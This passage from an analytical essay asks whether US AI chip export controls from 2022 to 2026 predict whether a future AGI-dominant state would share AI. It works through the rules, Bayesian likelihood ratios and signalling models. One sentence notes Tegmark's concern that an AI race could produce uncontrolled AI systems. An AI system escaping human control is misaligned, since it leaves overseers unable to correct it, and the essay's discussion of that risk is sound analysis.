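# Does present AI export policy predict how a future dominant AI power would behave?

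## AI export policy and the question it raises

Export controls forbid the supply of listed goods, software, technology or services to foreigners, or require a government licence for it. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States, mainly targeting China, has also applied them to the chips used to train and run AI models, to the machines that make those chips and, since November 2026, to the renting of chips in data centres abroad.

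People also cite the controls as evidence of how a future dominant AI power would behave. Many people who work on AI expect it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Some of them think the first state to get there could become a hegemon, a state so much stronger than the others that it can largely set the terms of their relations. Nobody can yet observe whether such a state would share what it had gained, so the argument relies on how the leading state treats its AI now.

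### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues the controls. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers more than exports from the United States. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites power over those exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. It also cites power to act without first asking for public comment. Most of the AI rules are "interim final rules", which take effect at once and are open to comment afterwards.

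A licence is the Bureau's permission for a transaction the rules otherwise forbid. The exporter applies, and officials decide under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. A licence requirement is therefore not quite a ban, and the Bureau can substantially loosen or tighten the flow of chips without changing the list of chips that need a licence.

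The key measure for chips is total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do in a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Factories in Taiwan make most such chips, but US rules still apply to them because the Bureau claims jurisdiction over foreign items made using certain American technology. On the same basis, it can control chipmaking equipment built by foreign companies.

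Remote computing was long the gap in the export controls. A company in Shanghai can use a chip without owning it by renting time in a Malaysian data centre. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports left China free to "access our tech through the cloud", according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), carried by ABC News.

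Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. The Bureau tried to control them once, in January 2025, but never enforced that control and has since removed it.

### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, the Bureau began to require licences for sending China advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking items. The rule also covered transactions that support supercomputers or advanced chip factories there.

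- October 2023. The Bureau tightened the chip thresholds in a further *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The earlier thresholds had depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had sold China versions with that one speed cut back. From 17 November 2023 the licence requirement also followed companies with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country to wherever in the world they operated, as the Bureau reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

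- December 2024. The Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and more chipmaking equipment. It also extended its reach over foreign-made items. The law firm Covington counted eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones in *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

- January to May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published five days before it left office, made the chip licence requirement worldwide. Eighteen close allies could still buy more or less freely. Most other countries, Poland and India among them, faced a cap of about 790 million units of total processing performance each through 2027, or some 50,000 H100s. Arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out. The framework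 also required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

- April to August 2025. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 thresholds and sell in China. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

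- September 2025. The Bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, then suspended the extension in November. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

- December 2025 and January 2026. President Trump announced on 8 December that the government would license sales of Nvidia's H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, and would take 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

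- November 2026. The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Accounts of the starting date differ. The Bureau's own press release carries the date of 15 November, and the Associated Press reported on the 16th that the rule "took effect immediately". But the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register. That happened on 19 November, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (The text speaks of "super intelligence" throughout. This is only the federal government's new term for AI, by executive order, and implies nothing about how capable the systems are.)

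Under the first part of the rule, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The embargo list includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, not on where the data centre is, though Johnson's article is misleading on this point.

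"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across any data centres that work as one. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the many tens of thousands of chips that leading developers use to train their models. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Operators already serving them before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials will review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, need no licence.

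Second, the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, none of which is under a US arms embargo. The Bureau cites the risk of diversion, in which chips sold to buyers there end up with someone else. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with these chips without this licence, while a Malaysian company must apply for one. Both are still subject to the control on serving Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five. Possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion include import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system, according to the Bureau.

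A third part requires chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a country that needs a licence.

Finally, the rule formally rescinds the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights. The licence requirement is no longer worldwide. It applies to the country groups that the older rules covered, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East, and to the five new countries.

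Commerce issued all this but apparently did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security's press office, credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has mostly pushed for stricter controls. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. Negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. Three other bills advanced in 2026.

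The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. According to a summary from its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks (2026), before approving a licence for weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale will not reduce American supply or give unauthorised parties remote access. The Chip Security Act would require mechanisms to detect smuggling. As Rocco explains in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment from foreign suppliers. It would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the American restrictions.

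By July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills with support from both parties, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Jim Banks' website. Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) adds that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the annual defence bill, whose final text was still to come. None of the three was therefore law as of 4 December 2026. Lawler's separate bill, which would write control of remote access into law, has passed the House but not the Senate.

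### Why anyone reads this as a forecast

The leading state might promise to share the gains from AGI once it has it. That promise is easy to make, and if the state then became a hegemon, nobody could enforce it. Other governments must decide well before that point whether to rely on the leader, build their own AI or side with its rival, and they can judge the leader only by its conduct so far. Export policy is an obvious part of that conduct to examine. The rules are public and dated, and they cost American companies sales, which makes them harder to dismiss as talk.

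American politicians encourage people to read export rules as signals. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it "sends a message to the CCP that America is serious" about closing loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). In its press release, the Bureau reassured everyone else that the United States is committed to the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

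Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that countries aligned with the United States should be careful about staking their security on AI systems they do not control. The warning is based on Washington's inconsistency, with one president restricting chips and the next trading them, rather than on any settled wish to exclude other countries. But it still uses present export policy to infer how far others can trust the leading AI power later.

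### What a hegemon might do

There are at least three questions about how a future dominant AI power would behave. The first is whether it would share capability, meaning chips, model weights, or enough computing power for other countries to build and run advanced AI themselves. The second is whether it would share benefits, such as income, medicines, or AI services that others may use but not copy. Both kinds of sharing mean giving other countries a substantial part of what advanced AI yields. The third is whether it would at least refrain from coercing other countries, that is, using its lead to force them to do what it wants.

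The answers can vary independently. A hegemon could sell cheap AI services to the whole world while keeping its models' weights in the country. It could also pay every other country a generous dividend but cut off any government that disobeyed. Or it could share nothing and leave everyone alone, which might be better for a small country than the dividend.

The November rule already treats these things differently. A Chinese shopping site may rent unlimited American chips to recommend products, but the licence requirement applies when a Chinese AI developer wants them for training. This gives Chinese companies access to some commercial benefits without the capability. In the five new countries, the exemption favours American owners, so Malaysia can host advanced computing, and Malaysians can presumably buy services from it, without a Malaysian company controlling it. The penalties for governments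 that tolerate evasion are a mild form of coercion. Anyone forecasting from the rule therefore has to specify which kind of conduct they are forecasting. On its face, the rule bears most directly on capability.

The dominant AI power might not be the United States. China is the other obvious candidate, and its companies seem to behave differently. DeepSeek, for example, has released competitive models with open weights, which anyone can download. This may reflect Chinese state policy or the strategy of a company that is behind. A dominant power could also act through private companies. American and Chinese cloud companies already own most of the world's AI infrastructure, and a government that never built its own model might dominate by deciding whom such companies may serve. Export licensing is a limited form of this control.

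### The two views

On one view, the controls reveal very little about what a hegemon would do. Any state that leads in a technology of military value, with a serious rival close behind, would restrict what the rival can buy, whether it meant to share after winning or to keep everything. The policy is therefore about as probable from one type of state as from the other (a likelihood ratio near 1). On this view, the people who write today's rules also won't be the ones who decide about sharing. By then a different president and party may be in power, and they would face different incentives, because a hegemon has no rival close behind it and may find that it loses little by being generous.

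The opposing view is that a dominant AI power would keep excluding others. American export controls rest on a statute, a licensing agency, and lists of countries and companies. Every large chip firm has a compliance department, and Congress has learned to treat access to American computing as something to grant or withhold. New officials inherit this system and mostly add to it; Morrison Foerster's lawyers find a clear long-term expansion since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". A state that became dominant through AI would already have these controls in place, and nobody would be strong enough to make it lift them. People who hold this view can also point to Malaysia and Brazil, which are not America's rivals but now need licences. They argue that because the controls already reach beyond rivals, defeating a rival would not end them.

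## What makes a policy informative about later conduct

An official in Brazil's foreign ministry already has some opinion about what the United States would do if AI made it a hegemon. The November rule is informative to the extent that reading it should change a reasonable official's forecast, which is a separate matter from how severe the rule is or how much Brazilians resent it. If the official was already sure that any American government would issue such a rule, seeing it issued is no reason to change the forecast.

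*Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, measures a state's reputation for standing firm in a crisis as the probability that it stands firm now if it stood firm before, minus the probability that it stands firm now if it backed down before. The counterpart for AI is the probability that a hegemon withholds its AI if it restricted exports during its rise, minus the probability that it withholds if it did not. If the difference is zero, export policy is useless for forecasting whether the hegemon will withhold. Nobody can measure the difference directly, because there has never been an AI hegemon, so any estimate has to be pieced together from indirect evidence.

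### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

In models of this kind of inference, a state's type is the hidden aims that observers try to infer from its actions. Two types are enough for most of the argument. A sharing type has aims that would lead it to share capability, rather than benefits, after becoming dominant. An excluding type has aims that would lead it to keep others out.

Bayes' rule gives the correct change in belief. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

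odds of an excluding type after seeing the policy = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an excluding type would adopt the policy, divided by the probability that a sharing type would. The policy's strength as evidence depends only on this ratio. If both types would adopt the policy with the same probability, whether 0.9 or 0.1, the ratio is 1 and the official learns nothing.

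An official who wants to infer a state's intentions from its chip export restrictions has to estimate how probable those restrictions would be under each intention. A state that meant to keep AI for itself would very probably restrict exports. It is easy to overlook that a state that meant to share AI might restrict them too. If both states would be equally likely to do so, the restrictions are not evidence for either intention.

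People who start from different opinions can agree about the likelihood ratio and still disagree afterwards. If the ratio is 1.5, each person multiplies their odds by 1.5, so someone who thought a government was 80% likely to be an excluding type should move to about 86%, and someone who thought it was 20% likely should move to about 27%. They can't simply multiply by 1.5 again for every new rule since 2022. The October 2023 tightening closed a workaround that Nvidia had found in the October 2022 rule, and a government of either type that had issued the first rule would probably have wanted to close it.

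The likelihood ratio is a standard for how much observers should infer from a policy, and real observers often depart from it. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American leaders judged Soviet intentions under Carter and Reagan, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's. The cases best fit the view that leaders select evidence according to their own expectations and theories. They may ignore an action that required a sacrifice from the other side and put great weight on the impression a foreign leader made in person, while intelligence agencies rely on counts of weapons. Some people do not revise their beliefs at all when good evidence contradicts them. Foreign governments may therefore infer far more or far less from American export policy than they should.

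### Two senses of "cheap"

People who treat the controls as strong evidence often argue that the government must be sincere because restricting sales to China has cost American chip companies billions of dollars. This argument draws on a respectable idea, which Yarhi-Milo summarises, that observers should ignore actions that require no sacrifice because benign and malign states could equally well take them.

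How informative a policy is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely one type of government is to adopt it than another. If every type finds the policy equally attractive, adopting it doesn't help distinguish them, even if it requires a large sacrifice. The sacrifice is informative only when it deters one type more than another.

The economist Michael Spence made the point in 1973 with education. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how productive the applicant is. In Spence's model, the degree can identify productive workers if it is harder for unproductive workers to get. Collins, in *Economists 1, Biologists 0*, stresses that the result depends on this difference in difficulty, because without it unproductive workers would get degrees too. Raising tuition equally for everyone would not make the degree informative again.

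An act can also be informative when an honest sender loses nothing by it. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) writes that a credible signal must leave a hypothetical dishonest sender worse off, though not necessarily an honest one. For example, a leader who publicly commits to defend an ally, and would lose office for backing down, takes that risk only if bluffing. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) makes a related argument about threats that do the sender no direct harm. A threat over one issue can damage relations on many others, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason to keep quiet. When a state does make a threat, its rival can therefore learn something about how much it cares.

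Export controls could easily be the opposite case, expensive but uninformative. A government that fears what the Chinese military would do with more computing power might accept Nvidia's losses whether it planned to share AI later or to keep it. (Patell and Guest's model, discussed in the next section, gives a similar result for money that a state spends to prove its restraint.) Companies also bear most of the losses, while the official in Brasília wants to learn about the government's aims. The losses do show that the government cares enough about chips to override a powerful industry, but either type of government might care that much.

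The losses from restricting exports would reveal a state's type only if they mattered more to a sharing state than to an excluding one. Perhaps they matter slightly more, because a state that wanted the world to have advanced AI would presumably regret shutting out foreign universities and hospitals, and an excluding state would not. That would push the likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, but a sharing state that feared its rival enough might restrict exports anyway.

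The same test applies when Washington loosens the rules. It decided to let Nvidia sell H20 and H200 chips in China, but the government was to take a cut of the revenue, which either a generous or a selfish state would want. If revenue explains the sales, they are poor evidence of a willingness to share. The restrictions are likewise poor evidence of selfishness, because either type of state might impose them out of fear of a rival. Yoder identifies this as a general obstacle to judging whether a state's goals are compatible with one's own, because observers often cannot tell which of its interests an action serves.

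### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals, which a state sends for others to read, from indices, which observers believe because they are hard to fake. A diplomatic note is a signal. Yarhi-Milo gives social unrest as an example of an index. A state is unlikely to stage riots in its own cities to mislead a rival, but the rival will see them as a warning of aggression only if it believes that governments start conflicts abroad to distract people from trouble at home. The value of an index therefore depends on the theory that connects it to what the observer wants to know.

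Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) reports that scholars now commonly refer to signals and indices as "cheap talk" and "costly signals", which distinguishes the two by how much the sender gives up. This seems to miss that the sender of a costly signal still chose it for its effect on an audience, whereas an index such as a riot has no sender. Snyder's own description of indices is broader, since it also covers conduct too integral to an actor's character to fake.

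Politicians use export controls as signals, as Moolenaar did when the November rule came out, but the rule itself is in one respect closer to an index. Its main purpose is to keep Chinese developers from renting advanced chips, and it would serve that purpose even if no foreign government read it. Licensing decisions are a better index than the text of the rules, because the Bureau could publish a severe rule and then quietly approve most applications.

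If officials enforce the controls and Chinese companies go without the chips, that is hard-to-fake evidence that the United States wants China to have fewer chips while the two countries are competing. But a state that intended to share AI after the competition might want the same thing, so the evidence does not necessarily show what the United States intends to do afterward.

An index can also lose its value once the state knows that others are watching it. If Brazil and Malaysia began to choose their AI partners by reading export rules, American officials would have a reason to write rules that appealed to them. An excluding state that needed partners would have an especially good reason to make its rules look generous. Obscure provisions might then be better evidence than prominent ones. The exemption for American-owned companies in the five new countries is a possible example, since it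 matters a great deal to cloud companies and was presumably not written to win over foreign governments. It suggests a preference for American ownership of computing power, but a government that worried only about smuggling, and trusted its own companies more than foreign ones, might have written the same exemption.

### From policy to conduct in three links

Even an observer who could read present aims perfectly would not yet have a forecast. To get from today's controls to a future hegemon's conduct takes three links:

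1. from the policy to the state's present aims;
2. from its present aims to its aims when it becomes dominant;
3. from those later aims to what it does with its dominance.

The likelihood ratio concerns only the link from policy to present aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems that can arise between present aims and later conduct. The paper is about how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That question is narrower than sharing, but both problems apply to sharing too.

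One is type shift, a change in a state's aims between when others observe it and when it becomes dominant. New people take office, and incumbents change their minds. Patell and Guest add that adversaries may expect a drift towards aggression as dominance comes within reach, because no official has ever been tested by so much power. How quickly aims change depends on whose aims they are. Renshon and colleagues point out that "the country" is a bundle of people, institutions and slowly changing habits, and they argue that a reputation should attach most to whoever has most influence over the decision. If export policy expresses one president's preferences, much of what the official in Brasília has learned will be out of date when that president leaves. If it expresses a consensus in Congress, the lesson might last for decades. A later section examines studies of leadership change that bear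 on which of these is closer to the truth.

The other problem is power shift, a change in relative strength large enough to alter what a state gains or risks by each course of action. Patell and Guest observe that how the United States acts now may not be relevant to a future in which other countries constrain it far less. Economic growth from AI could also make sums that look enormous today seem trivial. Yoder makes a similar argument about rising powers in general. A weak state with hostile aims behaves well because it fears a stronger one, so its good behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do once the fear has gone. In a chip race, a close rival could instead force a generous state to be restrictive, and its restrictions would also be a poor guide to what it would do without that pressure.

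Export policy is uninformative if any one of the links fails completely. If sharing and excluding states are equally likely to restrict exports, the official cannot tell from a restriction which type of state imposed it. If present aims have no bearing on later aims, identifying the present type doesn't help. And if every hegemon would withhold AI regardless of its aims, even knowing its later aims adds nothing. People tend to overlook this last case because the official could still be certain that the hegemon would withhold AI, even though export policy contributed nothing to that certainty.

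Yoder mentions a case that shows how hard it can be to say which link failed. In the late nineteenth century, a declining Britain had to judge whether the rising, strongly protectionist United States shared its preference for an open world economy. American tariffs might have meant that it did not, but a country that liked open trade could also have kept its tariffs high while benefiting from Britain's open market. Anyone who forecast from the tariffs would have been badly wrong about the 1940s, when the United States led the creation of a more open trading order. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the tariffs had always been weak evidence of American aims, the aims changed over fifty years, or dominance made openness more profitable.

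### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. They show how the links combine and are not estimates of anything.

The official starts by giving each type a probability of 50%. Suppose an excluding type would restrict exports with probability 0.9 and a sharing type with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so seeing restrictions raises the odds of an excluding type from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

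Next, suppose that each change of leadership has a 0.2 probability of flipping the state's aims, in either direction. After one change, the probability that the state is an excluding type is 56%, which is the probability that it was one before and stayed that way (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) plus the probability that it was a sharing type and flipped (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). After a second change, the probability falls to 53.6%.

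Finally, suppose that an excluding type would withhold capability with probability 0.8 once dominant, and a sharing type with probability 0.4. These probabilities aren't 1 and 0 because a selfish hegemon might share out of self-interest, and a generous one might withhold for fear of misuse. Without any evidence from export policy, the official should put the probability of withholding at 60%, halfway between the two. After seeing the restriction and allowing for one change of leadership, the official should raise that forecast to 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.4, or 62.4%, an increase of 2.4 percentage points.

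The forecast of withholding is weak mainly because export policy is weak evidence of present aims. Even without a change of leadership, the forecast would have reached only 64%. Suppose instead that a sharing type would restrict exports with probability 0.1, so that the likelihood ratio is 9. The restriction then raises the probability of an excluding type to 90%. One change of leadership reduces this to 74%, and the forecast of withholding is 69.6%.

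| Changes of leadership | Forecast of withholding if a sharing type restricts with probability 0.6 | Forecast of withholding if a sharing type restricts with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 60.3% | 61.2% |

After two changes of leadership, the forecast based on the stronger evidence is still higher than the weaker evidence could make it with no changes. On these numbers, the official would do better to find out how a sharing state would behave in a chip race than to study the turnover of presidents. This does not hold for all numbers. If each change flipped the state's aims with probability 0.45, even the stronger evidence would move the forecast by only 1.6 points after one change.

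The general pattern is simple. Each change of leadership multiplies the distance between the probability of an excluding type and one half by 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that aims flip. After n changes, what remains is the persistence factor, (1 − 2p)^n. With p = 0.2 it is 0.6 after one change and about 0.08 after five, while with p = 0.05 it is still about 0.59 after five. The policy's whole effect on the forecast is then a product:

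change in forecast = change in the probability of an excluding type today × (1 − 2p)^n × difference in conduct between the types

With the original numbers, this is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.024, the same 2.4 points as before. Because the three terms are multiplied, the effect is zero if any of them is zero. The persistence factor is zero when p is one half. If p is above one half, aims are more likely to reverse than to persist, as in a country where each party undoes the other's work. Policy would still be informative then, but the official would have to count the changes of leadership to know whether to expect the same aims or the opposite ones.

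The example also assumes that aims are equally likely to change in either direction. In an appendix, Patell and Guest consider a restrained state that may become aggressive with probability p, but not the reverse. An observer who is certain that the state is restrained today can then be at most 1 − p certain that it will be restrained later. If sharing states in the example became excluding ones with probability 0.2, and never the reverse, the forecast of withholding after one change would be 67.2%, which is higher than 62.4%. But given this drift towards exclusion, the official would have expected 64% without seeing any policy, so the controls add only 3.2 points.

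On the original numbers, a decision not to restrict exports would have been much more informative than the restriction was. An excluding state leaves exports open with probability 0.1 and a sharing state with probability 0.4, so openness would have lowered the probability of an excluding type from 50% to 20%. After one change of leadership, the forecast of withholding would be 52.8%, 7.2 points below where it started. Subtracting this from the forecast after a restriction, as Renshon and colleagues do, gives 62.4 − 52.8, or 9.6 points. Export policy as a whole is therefore moderately informative in this example, but most of the information would have come from openness, which did not occur. Seeing a state do something cannot change a forecast very much when most states of either type would do it.

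All of these calculations treat today's policy only as evidence about aims. People who expect exclusion to continue would object that the policy also affects later conduct, because the laws and agencies behind it could outlast the aims that produced them. Restrictions could then make later withholding more likely even if both types of state were equally likely to impose them.

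## Whether a sharing state and an excluding state would adopt the same controls

In the worked example, the official's forecast depended heavily on how likely a sharing state was to restrict exports. People who think export policy reveals little are in effect claiming that this probability is high.

The argument that both states would adopt the same controls comes from realism, the school of international relations that explains state behavior mainly by the need for self-protection. A leader that sells a hostile rival the means to catch up may lose its lead and then its safety. A leader that hopes to share its gains one day can't do so after losing, so it has nearly as much reason as a selfish leader to refuse the sale. Game theorists use the term "pooling" for cases where different types of actor behave alike.

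This explains why the United States would keep AI chips from China, but not why any state would keep them from Brazil or refuse to sell China a medicine that AI had helped discover.

### Excluding first and sharing later

In the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy of exclusion now and sharing later. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* quotes the passage at length to attack it. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually its adversaries would be better off accepting the same terms and would "give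 up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

A government that followed this strategy would have issued the October 2022 controls and would probably have tightened them since. A sharing government of this kind is about as likely to restrict chip exports to China as an excluding government, with a probability close to 1 for both.

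Amodei's coalition would share AI's benefits with other countries, but the passage doesn't offer them the ability to build powerful AI themselves, so the coalition might well act as an excluding state on capability. The strategy is therefore a good reason not to infer from chip controls that a dominant power would hoard medicines or income. It should not reassure a country that hopes to receive the capability, because the controls on it might continue.

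China's government might not regard the offer as generous either. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, supports the strategy and expects the coalition to use the same AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that Chinese citizens could build a movement for democratic reform. Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts more weight on containment, arguing that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Amodei gives nearly the same advice in both of his essays, to keep chips and the tools for making them from China. Because he recommends such similar controls while stressing generosity in one essay and containment in the other, a foreign official will struggle to tell from a government's controls which of the two it intends.

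Tegmark objects that the race this strategy requires would probably end with AI systems that nobody controls. In that case no government could share anything, whatever it had intended. Any forecast of how a dominant AI power would behave has to assume that it still controls its AI.

### Patell and Guest's signalling game

A well-meaning leading state might try to prove that it is not aggressive. Patell and Guest model this as a game between two states. State A is about to acquire a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets one state secure the outcomes it wants against all others and keep that position. State B fears that A will use the advantage to end B's independence.

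1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, while B knows only the probability of each. A then decides whether to send a signal of restraint, which has a cost of m.
2. B observes the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
3. If there is no war, A gains its advantage and either exploits it or refrains. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. It costs B an amount L, which is larger than c, so B would rather fight than let A exploit it.

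The appendices cover four kinds of signal, which differ in when A incurs m. In the table, V is zero if A is restrained.

| Kind of signal | Example | A's payoff if B attacks | A's payoff if it exploits | A's payoff if it refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Money spent now | −c − m | V − m | −m |
| Instalment cost | Upkeep of a foreign base | −c | V − m | −m |
| Tied hands | A public promise that would hurt A's reputation to break | −c | V − m | 0 |
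| Reducible cost | Assets that a third party returns if A behaves | −c − m | V − m | 0 |

Sunk costs cannot separate a restrained state from an aggressive one. Suppose that A would lose c = 10 in a war and that an aggressive A values dominance at V = 50. For a signal to separate the two types, a restrained A must send it and an aggressive A must not. B would then trust a state that sent the signal and attack one that did not. A restrained A would spend up to 10 on the signal, because it would lose that much in a war. An aggressive A would spend up to 60, because the signal lets it avoid the war and go on to win dominance. An aggressive A would therefore send any signal that a restrained A would send. In general, separation requires the amount spent on the signal, m, to be at most c and at least c + V, which is impossible when V is positive.

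If both types of A incur the cost, B's estimate of A doesn't change. B attacks if it thinks the probability that A is aggressive is above c / L. If the cost of war (c) is 10 and the loss from losing independence (L) is 100, B attacks at any probability above 10%. Like sunk costs, instalment costs don't help B tell the types apart, because A incurs them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

Tied hands and reducible costs work better because A can avoid the costs by not exploiting its advantage. If m is at least V, even an aggressive A gains nothing by exploiting it, so both types send the signal and refrain. B is then safe, though it still doesn't know which type it faces. The signals would reveal A's type only if an aggressive A preferred fighting a war now to holding an advantage and leaving it unused. Patell and Guest suggest that it might if it were very worried about B catching up.

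### Could an excluding state fake generosity?

The game is about shows of restraint, and refusing to sell chips to a rival is not one, so the game does not prove that chip controls are uninformative. The incentive to imitate still applies, however. An excluding state may gain more from looking generous than a sharing state does, because it expects to benefit from dominance later. Open export policies may therefore be weak evidence too.

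In the earlier worked example, leaving exports open lowered the probability of an excluding type from 50% to 20%, because an excluding state had only a 0.1 probability of doing so. Suppose the wish to look generous raises that 0.1 probability to 0.3. Leaving exports open then lowers the probability of an excluding type only to 43%. Restricting them also becomes less informative, raising the probability of an excluding type to 54% instead of 60%, because an excluding state is now less likely to restrict.

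Some people openly recommend sharing AI as a way to win. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as advocating the free spread of American open-source models to give American and Western AI "absolute global dominance". A foreign official who saw only the free models might mistake this strategy for generosity.

However, the game leaves out the possibility that selling chips shrinks the leader's lead. In a variation, the observer is Brazil, which can't start a preventive war but can take its business to China. Suppose that any leader loses 10 if Brazil leaves, and that an open policy makes any leader lose 4 and lowers its chance of dominance by 10 percentage points. If dominance is worth 100 to an excluding state and nothing to a sharing state, the excluding state loses 14 by being open and the sharing state loses 4, so only the sharing state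 will choose openness to keep Brazil. But if openness lowers the chance of dominance by only 2 percentage points, the excluding state loses 6, and both types will choose it. An excluding state can therefore imitate a sharing state more easily by selling older chips that leave its lead intact than by selling chips that put its lead at risk.

The two types of state again adopt the same controls if the sharing state also wants the lead, as Amodei's coalition does. If the lead is worth 100 to it as well, it too loses 14 by opening up, so both states keep their best chips at home. This is the realist argument, and it is strongest for sales to China, which affect the American lead most. Refusing to supply countries that pose no threat does little for the lead and drives away partners, but an excluding state might still refuse in order to keep those countries dependent. So a government's treatment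 of countries other than China might reveal something about its type, even if denying chips to China reveals almost nothing.

### Restrictions on allies and neutral countries

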